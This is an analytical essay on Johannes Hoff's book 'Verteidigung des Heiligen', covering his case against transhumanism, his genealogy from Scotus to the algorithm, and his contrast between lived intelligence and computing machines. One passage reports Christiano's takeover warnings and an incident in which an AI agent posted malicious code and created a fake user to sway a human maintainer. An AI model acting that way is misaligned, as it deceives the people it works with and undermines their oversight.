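# Johannes Hoff's "Verteidigung des Heiligen" (2021) and its anthropology of the digital transformation

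## The book and its case against transhumanism

Johannes Hoff's *Verteidigung des Heiligen* ("Defence of the Sacred", 2021) is a 606-page polemic about how digital technology is changing people's understanding of themselves. Hoff is a German theologian who teaches at the Catholic faculty in Innsbruck. He uses "anthropology" in his subtitle, *Anthropologie der digitalen Transformation*, to mean a philosophical and theological account of what a human being is. The digital transformation is the change that networked computers and data-based decisions have brought to social life. Hoff considers it the deepest break in civilisation since the invention of phonetic writing, which he dates to about 500 BC. He fears that people are learning to think like calculating machines. In his view, people differ from such machines because they can respond to the sacred and mature through it.

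Hoff came to this subject from the history of philosophy and mysticism. He took his doctorate at Tübingen in 1999 with a study of theology after Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, then wrote two books on the fifteenth-century cardinal and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa, one in German (2007) and one in English (2013). He spent twelve years in Britain, at the University of Wales and then at Heythrop College in London, before he took up the Innsbruck chair in September 2020. The University of Innsbruck's invitation to his inaugural lecture, *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung von Univ.-Prof. Dr. Johannes N. Hoff* (2022), presents the book as a synthesis of his recent work on technology with his older work on ancient and medieval mysticism. Long before he wrote about computers, he was concerned with whether a technical measure can settle what a living human being is. The university's list of his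 publications includes a 1994 volume in which he and Jürgen in der Schmitten attacked brain death as the criterion of a person's death.

### From manifesto to polemic

In June 2017 Hoff and five colleagues published a manifesto in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* against transhumanism, the movement that wants to overcome human biological limits by technology. *Wider den Transhumanismus* (Franck, Spiekermann and colleagues, 2017) warned that genetic, nano- and neurotechnology increasingly allow humanity to direct its own evolution, and called this dangerous. The other authors were Peter Hampson, Charles Ess and Mark Coeckelbergh. Sarah Spiekermann, a specialist in business information systems and Hoff's wife, said in *Vorsicht vor dem Mensch 2.0*, published in Harvard Business Manager, that they wrote the manifesto because an alarming number of scientists held a picture of the human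 being that was false and, at the present speed of technical progress, extremely dangerous.

Three years later, Hoff's emphasis had shifted. *Transhumanismus als Symptom symbolischer Verelendung* (2020) treated transhumanism as a symptom of an older and larger problem, "symbolic misery". This is the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's term for the loss of the shared symbols and practices through which people give their lives meaning. The essay is an early version of the book's first part, which has the same main title and opens with the same two theses in nearly the same words.

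The book began as the introduction to another. Hoff had planned an English work, "Magic Machines. Art, Technology and Sacramentality", and wanted to ground it in anthropology and the philosophy of technology. Once he expected to return to the German-speaking world, he started drafting in German, largely from lectures, and the material kept growing. About two years before publication he decided to turn the introduction into what he calls in the preface "a small German-language book", and it became the largest publication project of his career. The English work seems never to have appeared. An undated online encyclopaedia article, *Johannes Hoff*, lists publications up to 2025, but its last monograph is the 2021 book. The University of Innsbruck's *Johannes Hoff's Further Activities*, which covers his lectures and projects up to mid-2026, does not mention "Magic Machines". He has continued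 to lecture on the German book, most recently for the academy of the diocese of Mainz in January 2026.

Hoff divides the text into two parts and treats the footnotes as an optional third. He wrote Part 1, a diagnosis of about 300 pages, for readers interested in technology, anthropology and the state of the times. In the first chapter he traces the transhumanist picture of the human being back to late medieval theology and introduces the recent philosophy of technology. He attacks modern theories of body and mind in the second chapter and returns to older, holistic accounts of human nature in the third. In the fourth he examines how the human sciences and the competing schools of thought about technology are entangled with power, and in the fifth he explains what he considers the real challenge.

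Part 2, "Minimal Religion", is about spirituality in a world where the Christian confessions no longer dominate. Its four chapters move from the search for wisdom, through an "ABC" of Christian spirituality and a critique of the modern culture of resentment, to Christian doctrine. Hoff engages mainly with the German phenomenologist Max Scheler (1874–1928). The breadth is deliberate, because Hoff believes that science, technology, ethics, politics, culture, spirituality and religion have been drifting apart for more than 700 years, and he wants to bring them back into one conversation.

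### Transhumanists, bioconservatives and solutionists

The book's main target is transhumanism. Mark Coeckelbergh, who co-wrote the manifesto, defines it in *Transzendenzmaschinen* (2018) as a technological and intellectual movement that aims to use advanced technology to develop human beings and human existence further. The label covers people who agree on little else. Hoff waits until his fourth chapter to distinguish transhumanism from the various kinds of posthumanism. He deals only with the digital side of transhumanism, where the best-known names are Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom.

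The most radical digital proposal is to upload the mind to a computer. It assumes that the mind is a kind of program and the brain merely the hardware it runs on, so sturdier hardware would do as well or better. In the 2020 essay Hoff calls this an extreme version of Descartes' division between mind and body. He expects transhumanists who know some philosophy to object that they are monists, who don't believe in a separate soul. He answers that they have kept the division under new names, because they still treat the body as a replaceable carrier for something that could exist without it. This is a fair objection to uploading, but a much weaker one to transhumanists who only want a longer life or sharper senses in the bodies they already have.

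Bioconservatives, by contrast, hold that there is a given human nature that needs protection from technical intervention. Hoff counts Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel among them. He agrees with Sandel and Habermas that a new eugenics driven by consumer choice would erode people's sense that their existence is finite and not at their disposal. But he accuses them of confusing an experience with a biological fact. A biology student can prove from hard data that all human beings die and still not have grasped that this includes her. Hoff cares about this realization, which comes through love, friendship and grief, and which protecting the human genome would not secure.

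Hoff sides with neither camp. Following the philosopher Tamar Sharon, he argues that both believe one can say what an autonomous human subject is without mentioning the tools people use, and that they disagree only about whether new tools will free this subject or destroy it. Hoff himself starts from the view that nature, technology and culture cannot be understood apart from each other.

Solutionism is a wider target than either, because people can be solutionists without holding any theory of human nature. It is the belief that every problem has a precise solution, which good engineering, clever finance and efficient management will deliver. Hoff regards it as the basic attitude of liberal societies towards scientific and technical progress, and as an irrational faith that passes for reason.

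### The two theses

Hoff states his conclusions in advance, on pages 21 and 22. In his first thesis, he describes transhumanism sociologically because it is hard to define as a philosophy. He calls it a countercultural movement in the liberal tradition that matters because it is so popular with people in technology and business. Transhumanist discourse, he writes, is the ideological superstructure of an economic agenda that very large companies are advancing and that undermines the social, political and cultural achievements of civilisation. "Superstructure" is Marx's word for the ideas that grow out of an economic order and help to justify it.

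In the 2020 essay, Hoff explains how this is supposed to work by drawing on Joichi Ito, who, as director of the MIT Media Lab, had described the "singularity" as the guiding star of a new religion in Silicon Valley. The singularity, in this account, is a mythical supercomputer that will supplant human intelligence. Not every transhumanist expects it to arrive, but the argument doesn't depend on its arrival. It is enough that investors treat it as a goal worth pursuing, because it combines an older faith in endless growth with enthusiasm for computing power. Money then goes towards that goal, and the question of how a new technology will fit into people's lives is neglected.

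This explains the companies' interest in the story better than it explains why anyone else would find it convincing. To explain that, Hoff turns to history. He argues that transhumanists take to an extreme certain errors about the human being that go back to the late Middle Ages, and that doubters feel paralysed because the result looks like the logical end of everything enlightened science has taught them. In February 2025 he gave a lecture whose title called transhumanism a symptom of "an insane society". In the abstract, which the University of Innsbruck (2025) published, he again declined to treat transhumanism as a coherent philosophical system.

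Hoff's second thesis, which follows from the first, is that transhumanism is a "red herring" (he uses the English idiom). He argues that its adherents have a backward-looking idea of technology, so the debate about their visions keeps people from thinking conscientiously about the risks and side effects of unrestrained innovation.

In the preface, Hoff argues that people should worry about the gradual adaptation of human intelligence to the data-based decision procedures of anonymous machines, rather than about an artificial superintelligence that would displace human intelligence, as Kurzweil predicted around the turn of the millennium. He attributes this adaptation to solutionism, not to digital technology as such. It follows that better machines would not solve the problem in a solutionist society, and that the same machines could be harmless in a society with a different attitude.

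Superintelligence is therefore the first of several topics he puts aside. He is also content to leave robot rights to politicians and their legal advisers, who he hopes will not be misled by lobbyists for the big IT companies, as long as no technical path is in sight that would make the question a serious philosophical problem. He also declines to draw up a political programme, which is more surprising, since he says in the same passage that the present upheaval is shaking the foundations of the rule of law, property and democratic self-determination. He thinks daily politics would distract from the slower work of asking what the upheaval means for the modern picture of the world and of human beings.

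### Is superintelligence a red herring?

Hoff's method suits the first thesis much better than the second. In a footnote on page 21 he explains that his approach is genealogical. He asks how on earth transhumanists could become the visionaries who dominate the research agenda of their time, not whether their theories are well founded and coherent. We could learn a great deal about Silicon Valley from a good answer, but not whether a superintelligent machine is possible or how dangerous it would be. A belief can be true even if it spread because someone profited from it. But when Hoff writes that the danger does not lie in superintelligence, he is making a claim about the danger itself, which a history of the belief cannot settle.

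Hoff also argues, in the 2020 essay, that the fear of machines replacing people rests on an outdated picture in which humans and their artefacts are independent parties competing for mastery. He writes that humans, nature and technology belong together like the cock, the hen and the egg, so it makes no sense to speculate about which of them rules. This is plausible as a remark about human evolution, since people have never lived without tools. But things that belong together can still harm each other, and a society can depend on a technology from the beginning and lose control of it later.

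Hoff's thesis would have people ignore warnings like those Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton gave in Toronto in November 2026, at the AI Safety Foundation's public lecture series *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. His figure for the next year alone was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The percentages are one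 expert's judgement, but Christiano also described an actual incident. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, which posted malicious code on a public software platform during a British government safety test and then set up a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that this was reasonable. These warnings do not depend on a transhumanist view of human beings. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and that ordinary people can no more stop them than they can stop the US military. Such systems would not need feelings, a soul or an uploaded mind, so a takeover could happen even if all of Hoff's objections to the transhumanist idea of intelligence were correct.

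These warnings also fit badly with the first thesis, at least if one extends it to all talk of superintelligence. Constantin quotes Christiano as saying of the AI companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now", which is hard to read as part of the superstructure of an agenda of unlimited growth. Hoff's account of ideology explains Kurzweil's enthusiasm for the superior machine much better than it explains Christiano's dread of it.

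The two dangers are also compatible. The one Hoff describes requires neither very clever machines nor a loss of control in Christiano's sense. It could occur in offices and schools where every system does what its makers intended. If anything, it would make a takeover easier, because people used to leaving judgement to automated procedures are poorly placed to notice when a procedure has begun to work against them. All that remains of the red herring charge is the claim that talk of superintelligence diverts concern and research money from the danger Hoff describes. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that could only be settled by looking at where the concern and money go. Hoff's diagnosis does not depend on the answer, since people could be adapting their thinking to machines whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives.

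## How modern thinking about technology went wrong, according to Hoff

Hoff's objection to both transhumanists and bioconservatives rests on what he calls the triangle of nature, technology and culture. In the 2020 essay, he bases it on the work of the French palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, whom philosophers of technology rediscovered around the turn of the century. Leroi-Gourhan held that tool use came before large brains, and that the human brain evolved as it did because people were already using tools. Tool use also went together with new forms of cooperation, which passed from one generation to the next. If this is right, human beings never existed in a purely natural state, without technology and culture.

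The triangle doesn't depend on the exact order of events. It would hold just as well if brains and tools had evolved together, each favouring the other's growth.

### Tools that change their users

Hoff argues that tools change what their users want, so he finds it too simple to think of a tool, as most people do, as something that does what its user wants. His example is the love letter, whose writer follows a biological instinct and uses a technology to serve it. E-mail does this far more efficiently than quill and mail coach did, but then the inboxes overflow and people become too busy communicating to reproduce. Hoff explains this by comparing artefacts to prostheses. They extend the reach of the body's organs and so change how their users see the world, which in turn changes what they want. These new wishes come neither from instinct nor from a free decision.

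This happens in the living body (*Leib*), the body as a person feels it from within, not the physical object (*Körper*) that a doctor can measure. Hoff argues that the living body is neither an instrument nor a value-neutral product of evolution, because it responds to its surroundings before the person has thought about them. Babies smile back at a smile. They feel that something is missing when a person disappears from view, and an object the person left behind can comfort them. Adults continue to respond before they think, and often ask only years later what they were really looking for. Familiar tools merge with the living body and go unnoticed. Hoff notices his spectacles only when they are dirty and his laptop only when the battery is flat. Smartphones, in the same way, awaken wishes in people who have not yet considered what they want a phone for.

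Anyone who has picked up a phone to check the time and put it down twenty minutes later will recognise this. But it is an awkward example of a wish that nobody planned, because app designers plan many such wishes even though users don't, as Hoff himself says when he discusses the data economy.

He counts statues, rituals, stories and alphabets as prostheses too. He cites Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, who compared God's grace with technical aids to survival such as blankets and weapons. Hoff therefore doesn't want to go back to nature. When a technology disrupts people's lives, he writes, undressing and dreaming of a world without it won't help. They can only hope to find another prosthesis, perhaps a ritual or a habit, that makes up for the weaknesses of the first.

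On this view, autonomy isn't a plain fact about human beings. Following Michel Foucault, Hoff argues that modern institutions trained people to regard themselves as autonomous subjects. He still regards autonomy as a value, but one that people have to cultivate, and says that those who treat it as a fact use it as an excuse not to care for themselves or others. A transhumanist who says that everyone can decide freely what to do with a new technology relies on a power of judgement that the technology may already have altered. Bioconservatives who want to protect an untouched human nature are also mistaken, because there has never been one. Hoff compares prostheses to babies' dummies because they make people dependent and therefore vulnerable. People can't escape prostheses or invent one that would make them invulnerable.

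Hoff's criticism works better against Fukuyama than against Habermas, who does not base his objection to genetic design on biology alone. Habermas argues that people who want to talk to each other rationally must recognise each other as having undivided authorship of their own lives, and so must not regard themselves as products of someone else's programming. Hoff replies that no amount of ideal discussion would convince a person who lacked the relevant experience, and that Habermas has merely turned autonomy into a "quasi-fact" about rational beings. But how people come to accept a norm is a separate question from whether it is valid. Someone who thinks, like Hoff, that autonomy needs cultivation could have good reasons to want Habermas's norm.

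### From the Franciscans to the algorithm

In Hoff's view, people have always lived within the triangle. His explanation of why so many educated Europeans came to think otherwise begins with two Franciscan theologians of the late Middle Ages, John Duns Scotus (died 1308) and William of Ockham (died 1347). In the book's preface, he writes of a Franciscan "metaphysical rebellion" and traces both main schools of modern philosophy, the continental and the analytic, back to it.

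Hoff accuses the Franciscans of voluntarism, the doctrine that gives the will priority over the intellect, in a central passage on page 42 that the Frankfurt theologian Joachim Valentin quotes in his 2022 review in *Theologische Revue*. According to Hoff, they increasingly separated the freedom to choose from the effort to know oneself and the world. Other separations followed, including those between love and understanding, emotion and cognition, and nature and grace. Hoff calls this way of thinking "digital" because it works with clear-cut alternatives, whereas everyday understanding operates in the blurred spaces between them.

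The division between nature and grace matters most for technology. In the 2020 essay, Hoff says that the Franciscans wanted a strict boundary between the natural and the supernatural, which in practice meant separating scientific analysis from everything symbolic. Scholars could now study human society through nature and technology alone, and they left the stories and rituals in the third corner of the triangle to preachers. Secular reformers still sought salvation, but by purely technical means. Hoff's model for them is the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626), who equated knowledge with power and expected that subjecting nature would make life better.

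Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who had been Bacon's private secretary, supplied a matching view of human beings. He wanted a theory of society that would fit Galileo's physics, so in *Leviathan* (1651) he rejected Aristotle's view that people are social by nature and began with isolated individuals, each concerned with survival and advancement. He argued that only a sovereign lawgiver could bring them to live in peace, and compared laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them. Hoff thinks this view of people contradicts common sense. In his account, it succeeded because Copernicus had shaken people's trust in everyday perception, and decades of religious and civil war had shaken their belief in human sociability.

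On Hoff's account, neoclassical economists inherited Hobbes's individual and called him *homo economicus*, a person who always maximises his own benefit. Management scholars have long known that real people are different, but the model survives because it produces numerical forecasts and because those who use it can make people more like it. Hoff cites Sumantra Ghoshal, who argued in 2005 that bad management theories were destroying good practice by training managers to behave as the theories predicted. Drawing on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, Hoff argues similarly that in the early nineteenth century reformers were already adapting society to the market when a crude version of Adam Smith's economics came to be accepted as science. This step in the genealogy bears most directly on the present. Hoff uses it to explain how a false theory of human beings can become truer, and he thinks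 computers now make people fit such theories much faster.

Hoff calls the internet "Leviathan 4.0". People online may do as they like, but only within the options that the code allows. A law forbids certain actions and people can still decide whether to obey it, whereas an algorithm can act earlier, by predicting what they will want. Hoff asks why anyone should sign an informed contract with Amazon or Netflix when their systems anticipate customers' needs before the customers have thought about the options. He agrees with the political theorist Patrick Deneen that liberal societies have kept Hobbes's machinery but no longer have anyone to steer it.

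Hoff goes too far when he writes that algorithms have replaced agreements, rules and contracts. Amazon's customers still make a contract with every purchase and can go to court over it. But a firm can now do much of its steering of customers before the law requires their consent, and this weaker claim is enough for Hoff's argument.

### Symbolic misery and proletarianisation

Hoff describes the damage using terms from Stiegler. One is symbolic misery, the loss of shared symbols and practices, which he sees above all as a loss of attention. In the essay, Hoff argues that since at least the Upper Palaeolithic people have developed their intelligence by attending together to things that carried meaning for them, such as gravestones, cave paintings, scriptures and eventually films. This takes patience, which is eroded by an economy that earns money from fleeting impulses around the clock. People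 then swing between hyperactivity and boredom, and lose confidence in the values that bind them together in the long run. Hoff compares this process, which reduces the diversity of minds, to the destruction of species and the climate.

Hoff concedes to the psychologist Steven Pinker that extreme poverty, child mortality and crime have fallen, but objects that people don't live in a world of statistical averages. They have to make progress their own through stories and rituals, or they will not value it enough to keep it going. Stiegler called this slow process "transindividuation", and Hoff thinks there is no true progress without it.

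Proletarianisation, in Stiegler's sense, is the loss of knowledge and skill to machines and procedures. In the first of its three stages, which Marx described, factory machines took over the know-how of craftsmen. In the twentieth century the culture industry did the same to *savoir-vivre*, the cultivated knowledge of how to live. The third stage has reached political, economic and cultural leaders, who now trust systems based on big data more than the judgement of educated people with responsibility. Investors who once backed an experienced entrepreneur for the long term now play with performance indicators.

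The word fits the craftsmen better than the leaders. Weavers lost their skill, and often their living, because somebody else owned the machines, whereas a chief executive who follows a dashboard has usually chosen to and keeps the salary. But Hoff is thinking of knowledge, and there the comparison has some force, because a manager who has not made an unaided judgement for ten years may no longer be able to make one. Hoff offers no evidence of how many managers are in this position.

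### What happens in the hospital

Hoff's most concrete example is the modern hospital. He writes that nurses could once "waste" time talking with patients and relatives and immerse themselves in people's life stories. Today the hospital runs on systems for business, workflow and quality management, and it leaves thinking about what makes life worth living to another department. Nobody programmed the systems' performance indicators to support care, gratitude or shared joy.

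The triangle helps show how this could happen without anyone intending it. A workflow system is a prosthesis that extends the ward's memory. A nurse who uses it all day begins to see the shift as a list of tasks. Ten minutes of conversation at a bedside are not on the list, so they start to look like lost time. The nurse's idea of a good day's work changes without any manager forbidding these conversations, and new colleagues learn the job from people who have already stopped sitting down with patients. By then the technology has changed the culture of the ward, and the staff may not notice that they have lost something.

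Hoff describes a society-wide vicious circle. As people rely more on automated evaluation, they trust one another less to use their own judgement for the common good, and this loss of trust makes them need more evaluation.

For evidence of the harm to people, Hoff draws on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who reports that large majorities of employees in many kinds of work feel they are running ever faster on the spot, that many have inwardly resigned, and that diagnoses of depression and burnout have risen dramatically in recent decades. These findings concern employees in general, so they don't show how much of the misery on a ward comes from indicators and how much from having too few nurses. Some indicators also support good care, such as a ward's infection rate, which patients have every reason to want monitored. The hospital example is a persuasive account of how measured tasks crowd out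 unmeasured ones, but it doesn't show that measurement is harmful in itself. Hoff doesn't need it to, since in the preface he blames solutionism rather than digital technology. A hospital could do the same damage with paper forms, and could avoid it without giving up its computers if it had enough staff and fewer targets.

### The quarrel over Scotus

The medieval beginning of the story is much more controversial than the end. Hoff's essay supports it with references to the philosopher Charles Taylor and the theologian John Milbank, the central figure of Radical Orthodoxy, a British theological movement that blames modern secularism on a wrong turn in medieval theology. Milbank calls Scotus "the turning point in the destiny of the West" (Theopolis Institute, *The Scotus Story*, 2015). He objects to Scotus's doctrine of univocity, which holds that the word "being" has the same sense whether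 one speaks of God or of creatures. Milbank takes this to mean that God and the world compete within a common space called being. In his view, the doctrine lets people think of being without God, which makes it possible to think of a world without God.

Daniel Horan, himself a Franciscan, wrote the first book-length reply, *Postmodernity and Univocity* (2014). He traces how the story spread from Radical Orthodoxy to other writers, who seldom went back to Scotus's own texts. Taylor is among the writers he names, according to the online forum Syndicate, which held a symposium on the book. If Horan is right, Hoff's two authorities are not independent of each other.

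Richard Cross, a leading Scotus scholar, argued in the same symposium that univocity is a theory about the meaning of words. We cannot say that God is more perfect than a creature unless we can answer the question "a more perfect what?", and for that we need a concept that covers both. The concept of being is so thin that it applies to anything possible, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a common space. Scotus also agreed with Aquinas that creatures participate in God, a view his accusers say he abandoned. The historian Lydia Schumacher added that Scotus set limits on reason to protect the authority of faith. In her view, later thinkers took Franciscan ideas out of context, and the Franciscans are not responsible for that.

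Milbank replied in the symposium that the semantic reading is not obviously correct, since Scotus's own followers disputed whether univocity concerned logical or real being. He granted that this dispute makes both readings respectable, but still considered the semantic one mistaken and anachronistic. He also denied that Radical Orthodoxy had invented the story, saying that it comes from a long tradition of continental scholarship that began with the French historian Étienne Gilson. He added that one of its strongest versions is by Ludger Honnefelder, who celebrates Scotus as a founder of modern thought. This is a good answer to the charge of invention, though admirers of Scotus can overestimate his influence as easily as his critics can.

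Cross's argument does not refute Hoff directly, because the passage on page 42 is about the will and about nature and grace, and Hoff could give up the claim about univocity without giving up that passage. Other critics came closer in a symposium, introduced by Kenneth Oakes, on Hoff's 2013 book *The Analogical Turn*, which had already told a version of the Franciscan story. Matthew Moser complained that Hoff reduced a complicated history to a chain of single causes and did not "show his work". Daniel O'Connell objected to the contrast between good Dominicans and bad Franciscans. He pointed out that Aquinas and Scotus both defended knowledge through the senses, so if Scotus began the decline, Aquinas shared responsibility for it.

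Hoff answered that he was writing genealogy in Foucault's sense, and that the Franciscans had "only facilitated" modern thinking, which was not a necessary consequence of their ideas. He also cited recent French research, including a study of Scotus by Olivier Boulnois, and an earlier book by Schumacher, who later concluded that the Franciscans were not responsible. Following another French historian, Alain de Libera, he dated the decisive break to 1277, when Scotus was a boy and Ockham had not been born. In his view, the bishop of Paris drove philosophers to separate their arguments from spiritual practice when he condemned 219 philosophical and theological propositions that year.

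This is defensible as a modest claim about influence. Ideas can have effects that their authors would have hated, and Schumacher herself sees affinities between Franciscan and modern thought. But in the preface to the 2021 book, Hoff makes the much stronger claim that both traditions of modern philosophy go back "without distinction" to the Franciscan rebellion, and the modest claim doesn't support that. His account of the route from the Franciscans to modern thought has also changed. In 2013 he traced it through the Renaissance painter and theorist Leon Battista Alberti to Descartes, whereas in the 2020 essay he traces it through Bacon and Hobbes and doesn't mention Alberti. Both routes may be real, but when several routes lead from one origin to the same result, it is hard to tell whether the origin was necessary.

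### Does the diagnosis need the Middle Ages?

In the second half of the 2020 essay, Hoff describes the attention economy, the hospital, the decline of trust and Stiegler's three stages of proletarianisation, which begin with the industrial age. He mentions almost no medieval theologians there, and Hobbes returns mostly as a source of images. A reader who had never heard of Scotus could follow the argument and check it against what happens in a hospital or an office.

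Hoff's list of precursors also makes the medieval cause seem less essential. He names Lenin and Stalin alongside Milton Friedman and Margaret Thatcher as forerunners of digital control, and quotes a maxim he attributes to Lenin, that trust is good and control is better. Russia's religious heritage, however, was Orthodox and owed little to the Franciscans. Hoff could reply that Lenin learned his politics from Marx, and so from the West. But if the error can spread to any country through books and trade, finding it somewhere is no evidence of where it came from. Ordinary motives, such as an employer's wish to control workers he doesn't trust, might explain it equally well.

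The medieval story matters far more to Hoff's remedy than to his diagnosis. If theologians caused the trouble by separating knowledge from love and nature from grace, it makes sense to turn to the thinkers who kept them together, from Augustine to Nicholas of Cusa. A reader who accepts Hoff's account of the hospital but doubts his account of Scotus might instead ask for more nurses and fewer targets.

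## The sacred as what distinguishes humans from computing machines

More nurses and fewer targets would not satisfy Hoff, who thinks people are losing a capacity that no hospital reform could restore. In the preface, Hoff describes it as our gift of letting the objective presence of the sacred inspire us to transform ourselves and mature into full persons. He writes that this gift distinguishes us from "probabilistic calculating machines". His argument runs through the whole book and comes down to four claims:

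1. Computers process data, whereas human thinking belongs to a living body, feels like something and follows what matters to the thinker.
2. Such thinking responds to values that it finds and does not invent.
3. The highest of these values is the sacred, which moves people to transform themselves.
4. To understand human beings, one must therefore begin with the sacred, and not the other way round.

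Hoff states the fourth claim on page 318, at the end of Part 1. He writes that a human being is, before any definition, an image of the names, artefacts and places that awaken a sense of the sacred. On page 538 he adds that we can understand the word "human" only by asking about the sacred.

### Lived intelligence

Hoff directs the first claim against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and the wish for it to stop. Anything with the right pattern of causes and effects would be in pain, whether it was made of nerve cells or silicon. People who hope to upload their minds to a computer rely on this theory. In *Enlightenment Now!* (2024), Hoff calls functionalism the key to the contemporary view of humans as computers, and complains that humanists have never rigorously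 challenged it in two and a half centuries.

In the 2020 essay, Hoff objects that a process that didn't feel like anything could be called thinking only in a figurative sense. It would lack eros, the desire that makes one thought seem more significant than another, even when the thinker doesn't yet know what she is looking for. Someone searching for a word, for example, rejects one candidate after another without being able to say what is wrong with them, but recognises the right one when it comes. Hoff calls such thinking lived intelligence, and he thinks it can be lost. In *Zur Wiederentdeckung des Heiligen* (2022), he argues that people in the digital age need more than ever to cultivate it through "technologies of the self", practices by which they work on themselves.

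Hoff owes much of his account of the body to Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher. Fuchs describes the brain as an organ of relation that connects a living organism with its surroundings and does not contain a private copy of the world. Hoff and Oliver Dürr, a theologian at Fribourg and Zurich, develop this idea in *Umrisse einer trinitarischen Technikanthropologie* (2025). A forester, a woman out for a walk and a soldier with field glasses perceive the same forest differently because different things in it matter to them. A racing pulse or a feeling of disgust is already part of this evaluation.

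Hoff takes the idea that perception begins with wholes from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961). For example, a lecturer sees that his students see him, without working it out from patches of colour. Hoff uses this idea against Kant, who thought that the mind has to assemble its world from many separate impressions (p. 204).

Lived intelligence is the opposite of what Hoff calls dataism, the view that reality and the human mind consist of data and their processing. In *Can Scientific Agnosticism Be Rational?* (2024), he traces dataism to Galileo and John Locke. Galileo's physics dealt only with quantities and left out qualities such as sweet and sour or healthy and sick. Later thinkers described the mind itself as a device that receives elementary sense data and calculates the rest. Leibniz, who designed a calculating machine in 1672, hoped for a formal language that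 would let people prove everything "without the labor of having to think".

Hoff uses the success of artificial intelligence as an argument against dataism. In *The Gift of Intelligence and the Sacramentality of Real Presence* (2024), he argues that machines can now take over extracting patterns, which should remind us that human intelligence was always something else. This is a fair reply to people who had equated human intelligence with pattern extraction. But unless Hoff can say independently what human intelligence is, his argument comes close to defining it as whatever machines cannot yet do.

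### Augustine's memory and Google's

Hoff's most vivid example is memory. For Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop and theologian, the self stretches between remembering, understanding in the present and wanting something in the future, and is not a finished thing that one could inspect. After his conversion he retells his life in the *Confessions*, and events he had thought trivial or shameful take on a new meaning. Forgetting is part of this, because people who forgot nothing would find it hard to see their past differently. On page 250 Hoff contrasts this openness with Google's digital world memory, which holds people to what it has stored about them. He sums up this effect with a Sanskrit sentence from the Upanishads, *tat tvam asi*, "this is what you are".

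Hoff and Dürr give the more ordinary example of a photo album. Someone who chooses the pictures with care, including some from the bad years, can later use the album to see how the parts of his life fit together. An algorithm selects by other criteria, and may keep showing him things he should have worked through and forgotten while leaving out more important ones.

The example supports giving people control over their archives. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine could have a memory like Augustine's, because the comparison is between two ways of using an archive. The *Confessions* are themselves a stored text, and Hoff and Dürr point out that diaries have helped people to become themselves for thousands of years.

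### What a machine's proof shows

Mathematics is a harder test. Hoff follows Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that even mathematical reasoning must be rooted in lived insight or it will lose touch with the world. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. The result implies other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

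In 2024 Hoff could still point to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He wrote that biologists had mastered the problem but that the solution would remain "an explanatory mystery", because nobody can follow how the network arrives at it. This argument doesn't apply to a proof that a model writes in Lean, because anyone with the training can inspect the chain of reasons, whatever went on inside the model. If machines can match or surpass human results even in such proofs, the difference Hoff is looking for between humans and machines has to lie in experience and value.

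A mathematician who reads the proof may suddenly see why it works, but she can't make this happen by an act of will. Hoff and Dürr call such understanding "mediopassive" because it is both something she does and something that happens to her. Medieval philosophers called it *intellectus* and distinguished it from *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning. The conjecture itself existed only because people had found the question worth asking. But neither the insight nor the interest leaves any trace in the theorem, so an engineer who needs only the theorem has no reason to miss them.

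A functionalist would answer that insight and interest are themselves patterns of causes and effects. David Chalmers, whom Hoff criticises for thinking of the mind in computer metaphors, makes the best-known argument that this extends to experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do the same work. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that the sky looks blue. If silicon could not support experience, hers would have to vanish when a single cell was replaced, or fade while she sincerely described it as vivid. Chalmers finds neither possibility credible and concludes that she would go on seeing blue.

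Hoff could reply, following Fuchs, that a nerve cell functions only as part of a living organism, so no chip could perform the same function. But functionalists can include the organism and its surroundings in the pattern. Hoff and Dürr concede in a footnote that some advocates of embodied cognition understand embodiment in computational terms. The research on embodiment therefore counts against a crude picture of the brain as an isolated computer, but it does not refute functionalism.

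Hoff is right that one can't infer experience from performance, since the performance would look the same with or without experience. For the same reason, he also can't show from the outside that a machine has no experience. In 2024 he writes that present AI systems are unable to perform intentional acts, but he offers no argument for this claim.

### Values that people find

Hoff disagrees with most modern philosophers, who would say that someone who claims a tree enjoys the sun is projecting a human feeling onto a plant. He argues that trees and dogs do not receive their value from human observers. A dog can persuade its owner to go for a walk on a sunny afternoon because both live in the same world and respond to the same sun. Hoff doesn't think that a dog loves its owner as a wife loves her husband. The word "love" has related meanings in the two cases, as it would for Aquinas, but no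 single definition covers both.

This widens the gap between organisms and machines but narrows the one between humans and animals. Hoff and Dürr say that a toad's world differs from that of a beetle in the same pond because different things matter to each. If computers lacked only the ability to respond to values, the argument would distinguish toads from computers as well as it distinguishes humans from them. Hoff therefore needs the sacred to explain what distinguishes humans from other living things.

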